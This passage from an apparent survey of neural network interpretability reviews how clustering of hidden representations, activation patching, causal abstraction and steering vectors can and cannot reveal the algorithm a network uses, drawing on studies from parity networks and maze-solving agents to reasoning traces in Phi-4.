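Conversely, networks that compute the same function, arguably by the same steps, can have different clusters. Suppose a layer has two linear or ReLU units, and four inputs have the codes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But the codes are now (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), so 2-means splits the inputs by the first unit. If we scale up the second unit instead, 2-means splits them by the second. It would be odd to call these different algorithms, since the two units represent the same two quantities in both networks.

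*Not all solutions are created equal* works out how far this freedom extends in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes the hidden code h = W₁x and then the output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁,

but each hidden code changes from h to Qh. In general, the distances between codes stay the same only if Q is a rotation or reflection. The first layer can also pass on features of the input that have nothing to do with the task, as long as the second layer cancels their effect. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and one of the perfect solutions arranges the items' codes in the shape of an elephant.

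Similarity between codes reflects the function only when something narrows down these solutions. One way is to require the hidden codes and output weights to be as small as possible, by minimising

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. The remaining solutions differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same distances between codes, and the training data determine those distances completely. In the hierarchy example, items that are close in the hierarchy then have similar codes. Minimising the weights of both layers, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², also fixes the distances, but they then reflect a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Two networks that satisfy different constraints therefore won't match perfectly, even if they compute the same function.

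Noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution, because disturbing an output weight has a larger effect when the hidden activations are large, and disturbing a hidden activation has a larger effect when the output weights are large. The paper suggests that regularisation favouring small weights may have a similar effect. This might help explain why networks with different starting weights sometimes end up with similar clusters, as the three NETtalk networks did. Good performance on new data doesn't push a network towards such a solution, and neither does noise in the inputs, because its effect on the error depends only on the product W₂W₁ and not on how that product is split between the layers.

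Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. When a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units was trained from small starting weights to recognise handwritten digits, the similarities among its codes reflected the digit classes. Further optimisation then rearranged the codes of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. This network was found by a deliberate search, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such codes. But it does mean the absence of expected clusters is weak evidence against an algorithm, unless something in training limited the network's freedom.

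### A parity that the clusters leave out

Even after ordinary training, the most visible clusters may have little to do with what matters for the network's output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 bits to report the value of one bit and, through a separate output, the parity of four others. It did both perfectly on new strings.

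In the last hidden layer, the representations formed two clusters along the two main directions of variation, one for each value of the single bit. Parity made almost no visible difference. A researcher who looked only at this plot would probably conclude that the network copies a bit, and would miss that it also computes parity, which is the harder task.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the codes contained the parity information and that the network used it. They calculated the average difference between the codes for odd and even strings, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse the parity answer for every test string without affecting the answer for the single bit. The same method worked for the single bit but needed a larger change to the code. When they kept only the two main directions of variation, the network still output the single bit perfectly,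 but its parity answers were at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

The order of learning partly explains the gap. The network learned to report the single bit almost immediately, and a linear probe could read that bit with at least 98% accuracy even before training. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on parity first, the gap shrank but did not close.

A network can also represent parity in many ways. If it counts the ones, for example, its codes vary with the count, and only some of that variation lines up with odd and even. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation depended on the four bits in any way, treating each of the 16 bit patterns as a separate category. By this measure, the gap disappeared when the network was trained on parity first, but a large gap remained when it learned both tasks together.

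The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distances between each network's codes for the same set of inputs, then compares the two patterns of distances. By this measure, two networks that each computed two parities looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that only reported single bits.

Other details of training had similar effects. Features present in only 10% of the training data accounted for less of the variation than those present in half of it, and transformers represented features more strongly if they had to report them earlier. But the simpler feature was not always represented more strongly. ResNets, image classifiers with connections that skip layers, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. When each image contained three objects, they represented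 colour more strongly. So a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features are always exaggerated.

These networks had to output every feature, so all the features were equally important by design. In a network trained to give a single answer, the most prominent features might also matter most. Lampinen and colleagues mention concurrent work by Fel and colleagues, who found that simpler features tended to be more important to the decisions of ResNets trained on photographs, though complex features also contributed. Prominence may therefore be a better guide to importance in ordinary image classifiers than in these experiments.

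### The same score from different clusters

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) examined how training choices affect clusters. They trained image classifiers on broad categories, then tested whether the codes within each category formed clusters matching narrower classes that were absent from the training labels. One of their data sets had 13 broad categories with four narrower classes in each. They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information with the narrower classes.

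Nguyen and Kornblith found low scores when the broad categories were natural, and much higher scores when they assigned the narrower classes to broad categories at random. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural category by features its members share, but needs separate features for each member of a random one. This is much like the difference between joint and separate shape detectors, except that here the clusters changed.

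Some of the change could come from the images, since unrelated classes look less alike. *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure* (Rupashree et al., 2026) shows that certain networks preserve clusters already in their data. But the improvement in Nguyen and Kornblith's networks tended to be largest near the output, so training probably contributed.

The layer with the best clusters depended on the network's design. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, it was the first of the three fully connected layers at the end, while in ResNet-50 it was the last layer examined. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, moved VGG-16's best clusters to an earlier layer but did not improve them. A researcher who compared the two versions at a single layer might mistake this shift for a difference in strategy.

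Clustering and linear probes also gave different results on the same network. Probe accuracy on the narrower classes rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering score rose and fell. The standard classification loss, which earlier work had found best for linear classifiers on new tasks, gave worse clusters than several alternatives.

The most worrying result is that three networks differing only in their random initialization grouped the images very differently, even though their scores were very similar at every layer. The adjusted Rand index between their clusters was low in most layers. The clustering method had no random element, so the differences must have come from the networks' hidden representations.

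For example, separate runs of 2-means may split the hexagon by different pairwise orders. Each split has the same mutual information with parity, but any two agree slightly less than expected by chance (adjusted Rand index −0.11). Three researchers could therefore report the same score for very different groupings.

Nguyen and Kornblith found better agreement when the broad categories were random, especially in late layers where the clusters also matched the narrower classes well. This is a reason to train several networks and compare the clusters themselves as well as their scores.

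The clusters also depend on the researcher's choices. Nguyen and Kornblith scaled all codes to the same length, which improved the scores, and tried cluster counts from the number of narrower classes to ten times that number. The choice of inputs can completely hide the difference between two algorithms. On bit strings with at most one 1, a network that counts the 1s and a network that tracks their parity have the same two clusters, and only strings with two or more 1s can distinguish them.

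### Two ways to learn a maze

Clusters can still reveal differences that do not show in behaviour. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks with identical hidden layers to find the goal in a branching maze. One learned by DQN, which estimates each action's value, the long-run reward it is expected to bring. The other learned by PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action. Both networks solved the maze.

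Halvagal and colleagues compared the codes for positions in the maze with two partitions. The first grouped positions that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze. For example, in a two-by-two grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, the other two corners are mirror images, even though the best move is right from the top left and up from the bottom right. The second grouped positions with the same best action. The DQN had similar codes for symmetric positions, and the PPO network had similar codes for positions with the same best action.

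These partitions overlap, so Halvagal and colleagues checked whether one could be mistaken for the other.

| Pairs of positions | Share of all pairs | Of these, also equivalent in the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | 2.4% | 62% |
| Same best action | 30% | 5% |

Most symmetric pairs also share a best action, so a network that groups positions by symmetry will appear to group them partly by action. The reverse doesn't hold, and the PPO network's grouping by action can't be a side effect of symmetry.

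DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues tested Deep SARSA, which estimates values, as DQN does, but learns from its current behaviour, as PPO does. On a smaller maze, its network grouped positions by symmetry, as DQN's did. The difference in clusters therefore seems to come mainly from the objective.

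This is good evidence that geometry can reflect what a network has learned to compute. But the DQN network must output values and the PPO network must output action preferences, so part of the grouping may come directly from these required outputs, as with NETtalk's articulatory features. The symmetry signal was also weaker in the video game Pong, where Halvagal and colleagues could test only a simple mirror symmetry.

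They also moved networks from one Atari game to another and found that earlier training tended to help DQN but mostly made no difference to PPO or made it worse. This is a correlation based on three runs per condition, but the networks differed in both geometry and later learning, whereas Morrison and colleagues found a difference only in learning.

### What a limited reader can extract

Many of these disagreements arise because different methods can extract different things from the same code. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this explicit with a version of mutual information that depends on the reader. If V is the set of predictors that the reader may use, the usable information in a code Z about a quantity Y is

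I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the code, and H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest it can achieve with the code. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

How much information about parity can be extracted from a representation depends on the reader. An unrestricted reader can extract the full 1 bit from the reversal counts of the six arrangements, but a reader limited to logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum, can extract only about 0.02 bits. The limited reader can extract the full 1 bit from the three pairwise orders, because parity is linearly readable from them.

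Similarity between two codes also depends on the reader. Almudévar and Ortega measure how well each code can be reconstructed from the other using a chosen set of conversions. In simple feedforward networks, the results of representational similarity analysis closely followed this measure when only rotation and uniform rescaling were allowed (R² = 0.91). Using that analysis therefore, in effect, allows only those conversions. The two stretched layers look different by this standard, but a reader who can use any linear conversion can recover each exactly from the other.

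Almudévar and Ortega also prove that if two codes can be converted into each other without loss, they are equally useful for any task that depends on the input, provided the reader may combine the permitted conversions with its predictors. The converse fails, because two codes can be equally useful for one task while differing in everything else. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the similarity of the codes approached its maximum, the probability that they worked equally well for the task approached 1. But many pairs with dissimilar codes also worked equally well. (All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, and none involved transformers.)

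This seems to contradict *Not all solutions are created equal*, which found that the same representation can support different functions. But the two papers use "function" differently. For Almudévar and Ortega, it is what a reader could learn to extract from a representation, while in the linear networks it is what the existing output weights compute. Two networks with identical hidden representations can give different answers if their output weights differ.

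Networks also have to be compared in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega do this by stitching, in which a small trained layer connects the first part of one network to the last part of another. For parity, an unrestricted reader could convert either way between the halfway stage of swap tracking and the count of reversals. But for the order of A and B, the halfway stage contains all the information in the count and more. So a stitch from swap tracking to counting could preserve everything the counting network has about that order, while a stitch in the other direction would lose some information.

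## How can one test whether the network uses the clusters, and does this work in language models?

Clusters show what a hidden code contains, but researchers have to change the code to find out what the later layers use.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A match between clusters and a partition meets only the first condition. The third suggests a test in which we make one part of a network misrepresent the order of A and B while keeping the input the same. The answer should then be wrong in the way that a particular algorithm predicts.

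### A swap that can fail

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the source. To test whether the network uses a particular algorithm, researchers make the same swap in the algorithm by running it on the base but giving one intermediate quantity the value it would have for the source. They then check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

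Swapping codes can distinguish algorithms only if part of the base's code stays in place. If a layer's whole code is replaced, and no connection skips that layer, the network gives its answer for the source. For example, when all of BAC's code is replaced with CBA's, the answer stays "odd" in every network that identifies parity correctly, whether or not the two codes are close together.

Suppose the codes in part of a layer, such as a few units, form two clusters. That part might hold the answer to "A before B?" in the pair-comparison strategy, whether the network had to move A to the front (the first step of swap tracking), or the finished parity. The table shows what each possibility predicts when the base is ABC, which is even, and only this part's code comes from the source.

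| Source | Part holds "A before B?" | Part holds "did A have to move?" | Part holds the finished parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACB | even | even | odd |
| CAB | even | odd | even |
| BCA | odd | odd | even |
| BAC | odd | odd | odd |
| CBA | odd | odd | odd |

Under pair comparison, ACB and CAB are in the same cluster as ABC, so swapping them in doesn't change the answer. A source from the other cluster turns one "yes" into a "no", which adds a reversal and makes the answer odd. Under swap tracking, CAB is in the other cluster, so the prediction for CAB is odd instead of even. The row for BCA distinguishes the first two algorithms from one where the part just holds the finished parity. They predict that the mixture will be odd, but if the part held the finished parity, the mixture would be even because ABC and BCA are both even.

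A swap can also create a code that no input produces. If the base is BCA and "A before B" comes from ABC, the three answers become yes, yes and no, which contradict each other. A network that counts reversals finds one and answers "odd". A network that computes the weighted sum 2a + 2b − 1.5c − 1 from the same answers gets 3 and answers "even". The two networks agree on all six real arrangements, so only a contradictory code distinguishes them. But neither network encountered such a code in training, so an unexpected answer would be hard to interpret.

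### Causal abstraction

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many base and source inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Causal abstraction is the relation that these tests look for. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. Let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's quantities. H is an abstraction of L if

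τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each quantity. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each of the algorithm's quantities a separate set of units.

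Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. When the inputs are bits, the answer is yes exactly when the number of ones is even, so this is four-bit parity again. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

In the network's first hidden layer, two ReLU units compare the first pair of bits. One outputs the first bit minus the second, the other outputs the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 instead of a negative number. The pairs 00 and 11 both have the code (0, 0), while 10 has (1, 0) and 01 has (0, 1). These last two codes are about 1.41 apart, and each is only 1 away from (0, 0), so clustering by distance would not group the mismatched pairs together. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so swapping one mismatched code for the other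 never changes the answer. An interchange test can therefore show that a network treats two inputs alike even when their codes are far apart.

An algorithm's steps are usually harder to locate in trained networks. In a network trained on the same comparison task, researchers could not match the algorithm's steps to sets of individual units. They succeeded after rotating the space of a hidden layer so that each step corresponded to some of the new axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swaps along the new axes produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

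This makes the test more sensitive, but it also gives the researcher something to fit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs. It never compares the second pair on its own. But its two results together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible relabelling turns the circuit into one that makes both comparisons. Whether the circuit implements the two-comparison algorithm therefore depends on which relabellings we allow. Geiger and colleagues accept this and define implementation relative to a chosen class of relabellings.

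### Many explanations of one XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests identify a single explanation. They used a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained on XOR, because it was small enough for them to check nearly everything.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that still compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that do so perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

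They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score didn't show which of the two algorithms the network used.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

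These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because it has only four inputs apart from added noise. That gives 16 combinations of base and source, so an incorrect algorithm has few chances to fail. The 24 arrangements of four letters would give 576 combinations.

Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Perhaps a network that must compute more has less room for redundant structure. But a network with a larger task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

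Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting or controlling a network may not require a unique explanation. But predicting a network's answers is not enough to identify which algorithm it learned, since two algorithms can predict the same answers. They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which is more useful here.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

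Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, and a few other assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

Two assumptions are that different inputs always have different codes at every layer, and that every layer has some code that can produce each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough translation can then identify which input a code came from and make each swap land on a code that gives the required answer, so the translation itself carries out the algorithm.

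This proof would not apply if the codes within a cluster were identical, because that would violate the first assumption. It would still apply if they were only close together, since a flexible translation can magnify any gap between them.

The problem appears in experiments as well as in the proof. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one. With a flexible nonlinear translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

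A flexible translation also hid real differences. In a small network trained to compare two pairs, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, which suggests where the comparisons take place. With nonlinear translations, this difference between layers vanished. (Another algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else, stayed near 50% with every translation they tried. They put this down to a translation that was still not flexible enough.)

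The most common reply is to allow only linear translations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would expect if the test measures something about the model. But the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant quantities linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a distance along that direction, so a linear translation can't separate the two.

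Another reply is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the nonlinear translation on one set of names and tested it on a different set, accuracy was low. So the translation depended on the particular names and did not capture a general step in the model's computation. This is a stronger check than holding out random sentences, because their translations did work on unseen sentences with familiar names.

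### Clusters that borrow an effect

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, weakens the first reply by arguing that even a linear translation can make an unused cluster look important.

They imagine an English language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections. The model's outputs don't change, but its codes now separate neatly by gender. A translation can still make gender appear to control the verb.

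Let g be the direction of the new neuron and n the direction that makes the verb plural. The translation uses the direction halfway between them, u = (g + n)/√2. The codes for "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" differ by 2g, and the part of this difference that lies along u is g + n. Swapping that part moves the code towards "are", although both subjects are singular. Whether the move is large enough to change the verb depends on the model, but a linear translation that isn't a pure rotation can make it as large as necessary.

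The trick is obvious with the imaginary neuron, but real models may contain similar directions. The paper reports that distributed alignment search with linear translations found such features in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. Testing on new inputs would not necessarily reveal them either, since the link between gender and the verb in the example works just as well for sentences the researcher has never used.

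This trick can mislead a test of clusters, because it requires only one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that affects the output. A sensible check is to move the code along the separating direction alone. If the output never changes, the network isn't using that separation at that point, however well the combined direction performs.

An advantage of clustering is that a researcher who forms the clusters first and then swaps codes unchanged cannot make the test succeed by adjusting a translation. A success is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses the clusters, although the test is less sensitive.

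### A hidden labelling rule

In most of these studies, the researchers knew which task the network had learned, but entrants in a public mechanistic interpretability challenge had to work it out. The challenge's creator trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, using a secret rule to give each image one of two labels, and published the network without the labels. As hints, he or she told entrants that the rule was simple and that the network followed it on 95.58% of test images, and showed them one picture of a handwritten 1.

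A team started with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the layer's codes, and the codes formed a V when plotted along those directions. Images that the network labelled 0 were at the corner, while those it labelled 1 were spread along both arms. So the network reached the label 1 in two different ways.

The team then generated images that strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a 1, and many looked like its negative, with light and dark swapped. The picture from the hint lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative matched the other arm.

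By trial and error, the team arrived at a rule that subtracts 0.5 from every pixel of the hint picture, multiplies the result pixel by pixel with the image, and adds up the products. The label is 0 if the total falls within a middle band and 1 if it falls above or below it. The rule agreed with the network's labels on 96.2% of images, and the challenge's author confirmed that it was correct.

The confirmation covers only the rule the network follows. To test how the network computes it, the team intervened on its neurons. They had identified 48 neurons that detect a 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that seemed to do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero gave confusing results because the negative detectors' inactive level was below zero, so setting them to zero partly activated them. The results were clear when the team instead set each neuron to its lowest observed value. On images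 resembling a 1, accuracy fell to chance without the 1 detectors but barely changed without the negative detectors. The pattern was reversed for images resembling the negative.

Finally, the team simultaneously replaced each neuron's activation with the one it had for another image that their explanation treated as equivalent. A 1 detector, for example, took its value from an image that resembled a 1 about as much as the original did. This interchange test within groups left 93% to 94% of the network's labels unchanged.

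Unlike the networks trained on 2x + 2, the challenge had an independent answer, so it is good evidence that the geometry of a hidden layer can lead researchers to the right rule. But it involved only one small network, and the hint gave away a lot because the picture was the template in the rule.

### Clusters in written reasoning

When a language model solves a problem step by step, it produces a long text and has a hidden code for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) clustered these codes to find out which steps two Microsoft models used. Phi-4 is a general language model, and Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of it trained further in reasoning.

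Lippl and colleagues mainly used the travelling salesperson problem, in which the model must find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Strategies include brute-force search, which lists every possible route, and nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. They also used logic puzzles, competition mathematics and a task of finding paths through a tree.

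They ran the written solutions through Phi-4, took the codes from layer 17 of 40, and divided them into 50 groups with k-means. They labeled each cluster by reading its tokens in context. They also gave GPT-4o 50 examples from each cluster and asked for a short label. Its labels mostly agreed with theirs.

One cluster appeared where the model was choosing the closest city. Others appeared just before it started a new route, before it added up distances, or while it gave the final answer. Lippl and colleagues then described each solution by the share of its tokens in each cluster. Phi-4's solutions fell into two kinds, which turned out to be brute-force searches and guesses that it did not refine. Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions were much more uniform, and the written routes show that it tended to start with a nearest-neighbour route and then improve it.

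This is a promising way to sort hundreds of solutions by strategy. However, the codes came from Phi-4 even when Phi-4-Reasoning had written the text, so the comparison shows how Phi-4 represents what both models wrote. If the two models had produced the same text through different internal computations, their clusters would have been identical.

### Injecting a step

To test whether the clusters had anything to do with what the model does next, Lippl and colleagues turned each one into a vector. They averaged the output of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in the cluster, having chosen those heads because they mattered in simple tasks such as giving antonyms. They then added the vector v to Phi-4's code h at some layer while it worked on a problem:

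new code = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the label was right, the model should perform the corresponding step more often or sooner.

The table gives the change from normal behaviour under three conditions. The first uses whichever layer and strength had the largest effect. The second subtracts the largest effect of adding the same vector just before the output, where it can only make particular words more likely. The third uses layer 17 and a strength of 1.25 throughout.

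| Cluster's label | Behaviour measured | Best setting | Less the effect on word choice | Fixed setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +33.2% | +0.7% |
| Generate a path | number of different routes | +143.9% | +73.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute a distance | position of first distance sum | −86.5% | −44.8% | −85.9% |
| Final answer | position of final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −60.5% |
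| Compare or verify (1) | number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify (2) | number of verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | −26.1% |

At the best setting, every behaviour responded most strongly to a vector with a relevant label. The effect on distances and final answers is fairly robust, because it also appeared under both of the other conditions. The final-answer vector made a properly formatted answer with a valid route appear sooner, so it did more than insert the tag that marks an answer. Subtracting the distance vector made the model less likely to compute a distance, which is some evidence that computing distances depends on this direction, as well as being affected when the vector is added.

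The nearest-neighbour result is the most relevant to strategy but also the most fragile. It almost disappeared at the fixed setting, though Lippl and colleagues found that this vector works better at a slightly earlier layer. The verification vector did even worse, making verification words less common than normal. Some strong settings also disrupted the solution. At the setting that brought distance sums forward the most, the model produced no new valid routes.

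These experiments added vectors instead of using interchange interventions. An added vector can produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally produce it that way, as the invented link between gender and verbs shows. The vectors also came from attention heads across many layers, not from the clustered codes. To connect the clusters more firmly to the strategy, researchers could replace part of a token's code with the same part from another token in its cluster, then from a token in a different cluster, and see whether the next step changes as predicted.

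### Strategy or wording?

A text about choosing the nearest city contains words such as "nearest" and "closest", and a brute-force search contains long lists of permutations. Clusters that match these strategies could just reflect the vocabulary.

Some clusters clearly reflect surface features of the text rather than steps in an algorithm. One in the logic puzzles was active mainly on formulas typed in LaTeX, a format that Phi-4 used much more than Phi-4-Reasoning did. Lippl and colleagues had a language model sort the 46 more common clusters from the travelling salesperson problem, and it classified eight as better described by punctuation, identifiers or similar features than by a step in an algorithm. That may be an undercount, because several clusters in the algorithmic groups have labels such as "addition operation" and seem to cover little more than plus signs.

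Other clusters distinguish tokens that look the same. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, a model from another developer, three clusters consisted largely of whole numbers. One held distances between cities, another held distances used in a calculation, and the third held running totals. In Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions, the total length of a route fell into a particular cluster mainly when the next sentence compared or checked it. The code seems to contain information about the coming step that can't be inferred from the number alone. It might still be inferred from the preceding text, so this doesn't fully rule out wording as the explanation.

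The injections offer mixed evidence. Lippl and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector's effect from the 100 words it favoured most. For nearest-neighbour routes, the rebuilt vector had less than half the effect of the original, so the vector did more than promote words. For comparisons, it had more than twice the effect, which suggests that the original result was mostly about words. (The measure itself was a count of comparison words.)

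Lippl and colleagues also took four vectors from the mathematics problems, with labels ranging from solving equations to spatial reasoning, and injected them into Phi-4 while it worked on the travelling salesperson problem. All four increased the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes. They see this as evidence that different tasks share the same steps. But if four vectors with different labels have the same effect, a simpler explanation is that each pushes Phi-4 towards the general style of a reasoning model.

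Vectors for naming the first or last point on a path, which they extracted from short exercises without clustering, had more selective effects. When they injected one right after Phi-4 had written a route, the model mentioned the corresponding city more often, but not the other. These different, predictable effects are hard to explain by topic or style, because the two vectors came from nearly identical exercises.

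The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use to look for meaningful features in language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each hidden code from a few of them. If it could use only one entry at a time, at a fixed strength, the best dictionary would be the optimal set of k-means centres. Using several entries makes it more flexible, but it is still trained to reconstruct codes rather than to find what the network uses. If the training text contains many recipes, and their codes lie close together, an entry for recipes helps reconstruction whatever the network does with those codes. Its features may therefore largely recover clusters in the data.

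To separate strategy from wording, researchers could choose inputs for which the two explanations predict different results, as they can to separate swap tracking from counting. They could rewrite a nearest-neighbour solution in the format of a brute-force search, and vice versa, keeping the order in which each considers its routes. Clusters that follow the format would reflect wording, while clusters that follow the order of the routes would carry information about the strategy. In the second case, swapping codes between the rewritten solutions would test whether the model uses that information to choose the next city.
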